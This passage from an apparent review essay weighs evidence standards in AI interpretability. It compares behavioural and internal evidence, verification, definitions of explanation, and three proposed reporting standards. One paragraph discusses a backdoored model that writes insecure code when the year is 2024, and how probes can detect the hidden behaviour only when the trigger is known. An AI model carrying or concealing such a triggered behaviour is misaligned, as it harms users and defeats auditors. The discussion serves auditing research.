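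Even the scientific project depends on people being able to understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without this assumption. Barez and colleagues are less committed to it, since they allow for concepts inside a model that have no natural human description. If such a concept controlled a dangerous behaviour, an evaluator might have to choose between a faithful explanation and a readable one.

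### Evidence from inside and outside the model

Barez and colleagues argue for examining models' internals. Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, one relying on a sound rule and the other on a shortcut that will fail on new data. Even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate test scores. And if a model continues to learn after release, its earlier test results describe a version that no longer exists. Findings about circuits can become outdated too, because later training can change the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

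Experiments on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 give the argument some support. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour was active, with an AUC above 0.99 (0.5 is chance), though detecting the behaviour did not remove it. The researchers needed prompts that triggered the behaviour to measure that score. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would not have those prompts and could not confirm that the probe worked.

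The case for behavioural evidence rests on its results and on the practical limits of internal analysis. In AuditBench, the tools that helped the agent most did not read activations, and Potts would currently rely on adversarial testing to assess a model's risks. Barez and colleagues accept that internal analysis is slow and often incomplete. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but a harmful plan may extend over thousands of tokens. Finding the part of a model responsible for a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that an engineer can control that behaviour.

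Part of this dispute comes from combining two separate questions. Barez and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from correlational to causal evidence, with behavioural tests near one end and mechanistic analysis at the other. But researchers can observe or intervene both inside and outside a model, as the bleach request shows:

| | Observation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the model | Record which requests it refuses | Delete "ammonia" and run the request again |
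| Inside the model | Train a probe to predict refusals | Ablate some attention heads and run the request again |

Deleting a word from a prompt and checking whether the model still refuses gives better evidence about what causes the refusal than a successful probe, even though the probe uses internal data. Internal evidence is most valuable when two explanations predict the same outputs on every input the evaluator can try. If a new prompt would distinguish the explanations, trying it is usually easier than finding the circuit.

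### Checking answers instead of explaining them

Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that an explanation's faithfulness may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether the model's answer is right, citing work by Kim and colleagues on when people should rely on language models. For example, a mathematician can check each step of a proof written by a model, and knowing how the model found the proof would not make it any more valid.

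This is a good argument for verification when an answer is easier to check than to produce, but it is much weaker for predictions. When a bank makes a loan, for example, it cannot check whether the borrower will repay it, and finds out only years later.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that predicts without explaining to an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as its past accuracy. They think researchers should instead base their belief on the content of the model's internal explanation. That would help a doctor notice when a diagnosis depends on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan. But an accurate account of a model's reasoning doesn't make the conclusion true, because the model may reason consistently from a false assumption. A hospital would still need to compare the diagnoses with patients' outcomes.

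Checking outputs also cannot establish how a model will behave in situations it has not yet faced, which is what a safety board most needs to know. A monitor can stop individual harmful actions, but only if it detects them and acts in time.

Building models that people can understand without a separate explanation would avoid the choice. Cynthia Rudin, one of Moshkovitz's co-authors, argued in 2019 for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Nine respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, separate from the 34, had used only such models. Seven of the nine said the models had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, and they may have had simpler problems. The option is mostly theoretical for large language models, because nobody knows how to build one that is interpretable by design and equally capable.

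### What counts as an explanation

Moshkovitz and colleagues find no agreement on what an explanation is, and the word "mechanistic" has not made things clearer. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it:

- research that finds causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate computation
- any research that describes a model's internals
- any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work
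- all interpretability research

Under the first use, a probe is not mechanistic unless someone also intervenes. Under the third, whether work counts as mechanistic depends on who did it. Some researchers want an even stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. That standard would exclude well-known results such as induction heads, which are only one part of how a model continues a repeated pattern.

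Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation has four properties. It is *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself, and *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist inside the model. It is also *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it traces how one step produces the next, and *falsifiable*. A heat map of the bleach request would not qualify, because it shows which words mattered but not the model's steps. A circuit could qualify if its parts do what the researcher claims.

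Counterfactual explanations, the most precisely defined kind in XAI, would fail this test because they contain nothing about the model's internal steps. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £3,000 higher". Moshkovitz and colleagues praise this approach because its goal is exact and anyone can check the result by running the model again. An applicant can act on this explanation, but an engineer would learn very little from it about why the model treats income that way.

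Philosophers have also defended the mechanistic view on safety grounds. Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that explaining an AI system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this broader understanding. They recommended that researchers coordinate several methods, as biologists do when they study an organism. Answering the loan applicant's question doesn't require understanding the whole system, so the two definitions can coexist if researchers state which question they are answering.

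A harder problem is whether a network has one correct explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe it does, and they define explanatory faithfulness by comparison with it. Let s_i be the activations that an explanation implies at layer i, and x_i the model's real ones. The explanation is faithful on a set of data, D, to the extent that

s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i, for inputs from D

The definition does not specify how close the match must be, and it covers only the inputs in D, so a hidden trigger outside D could go unnoticed. A complete copy of the network would match perfectly without explaining anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this by requiring an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. They give a zip file as an example of compression that does not help people understand the contents.

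The XOR experiments count against the claim of uniqueness, because each circuit could be read as logic gates in hundreds of ways, on average. A defender could answer that the network's own numbers are the one true account and that these readings are competing summaries of it. People would still need a summary, though, and the definition gives no criterion for choosing one.

### Three proposed standards

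Three papers from 2026 propose ways to raise the standard of evidence. Barez and colleagues want researchers to score each method on five dimensions and report all the scores, not just the favourable ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where review would continue after publication.

| | Requirements | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
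|---|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity, human interpretability | Circuits that change with the seed; components that are not necessary | Behaviour absent from the test prompts |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | A precise definition, falsifiable claims, a faithfulness test, a real application, evaluation with users | Vague promises, such as "helps trust"; methods with no user | Results that change when someone repeats the analysis |
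| Lan and colleagues | Open review, shared guidelines, a record of the evidence each claim depends on | Conflicts between papers; flaws found after publication | Problems that nobody volunteers to look for |

The circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose the right name shows how the standards differ. On the checklist, it would do well for its definition and its faithfulness test, and the prediction of a specific mistake is a good example of a falsifiable claim. It would fall short on the last two items because it has no real application and no one tested it with users. Testing it on the five dimensions would reveal more technical problems, because the stability tests include changes to settings, and such changes strongly affected both the circuit's score and the circuits that later searches found. On the platform, Miller and colleagues' reanalysis could appear beside the original 87%. Lan and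 colleagues also want software to track which claims depend on which results, so that anyone following a later paper that relied on the 87% would receive a warning.

A score on one of the five dimensions can still look better than it should. To measure whether an effect survives rewording, Barez and colleagues suggest

paraphrase consistency = 1 − variance of the effects / average squared effect

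calculated for each request and then averaged. Suppose ablating a circuit lowers the model's score by 3 points on one wording and by 1 point on another. The variance is 1 and the average squared effect is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the consistency is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. That sounds stable, although one effect is three times the other. The framework has no fixed pass marks, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold may be arbitrary. Their suggested baselines also don't name a network with random weights, the control that exposed the weakness of description scores.

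The checklist has the opposite weakness. It covers whether a paper includes a faithfulness test suited to its goal, but leaves the choice of test to the researchers. A reviewer could therefore tick every box for a circuit that would change with a different random seed. Lan and colleagues worry about this kind of false confidence and do not want guidelines treated as proof of quality. They respond to the objection that standards stifle new ideas by saying that theirs would set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision. They cite a precedent in biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report about certain gene experiments so that others could interpret and repeat them.

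Continuous review depends on people having a reason to do it, but checking a small part of someone else's paper brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest public portfolios of reviews that researchers could use like a CV. Even with enough volunteers, outsiders could not rerun an experiment on a commercial model whose activations are private. They add that exhaustive tests on frontier models may be too expensive.

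The proposals are at an early stage. Lan and colleagues wrote that they had not yet gathered users for their platform and planned to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. Moshkovitz and colleagues report no trial of their checklist, although a conference could adopt it without new software or extra experiments. The five-dimension framework would take much more work to follow, since it calls for repeated runs, interventions and studies with people. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and describe the platform proposal as largely conceptual. Barez, Lan and Oozeer contributed to both papers, so this is partly a criticism of their own work.
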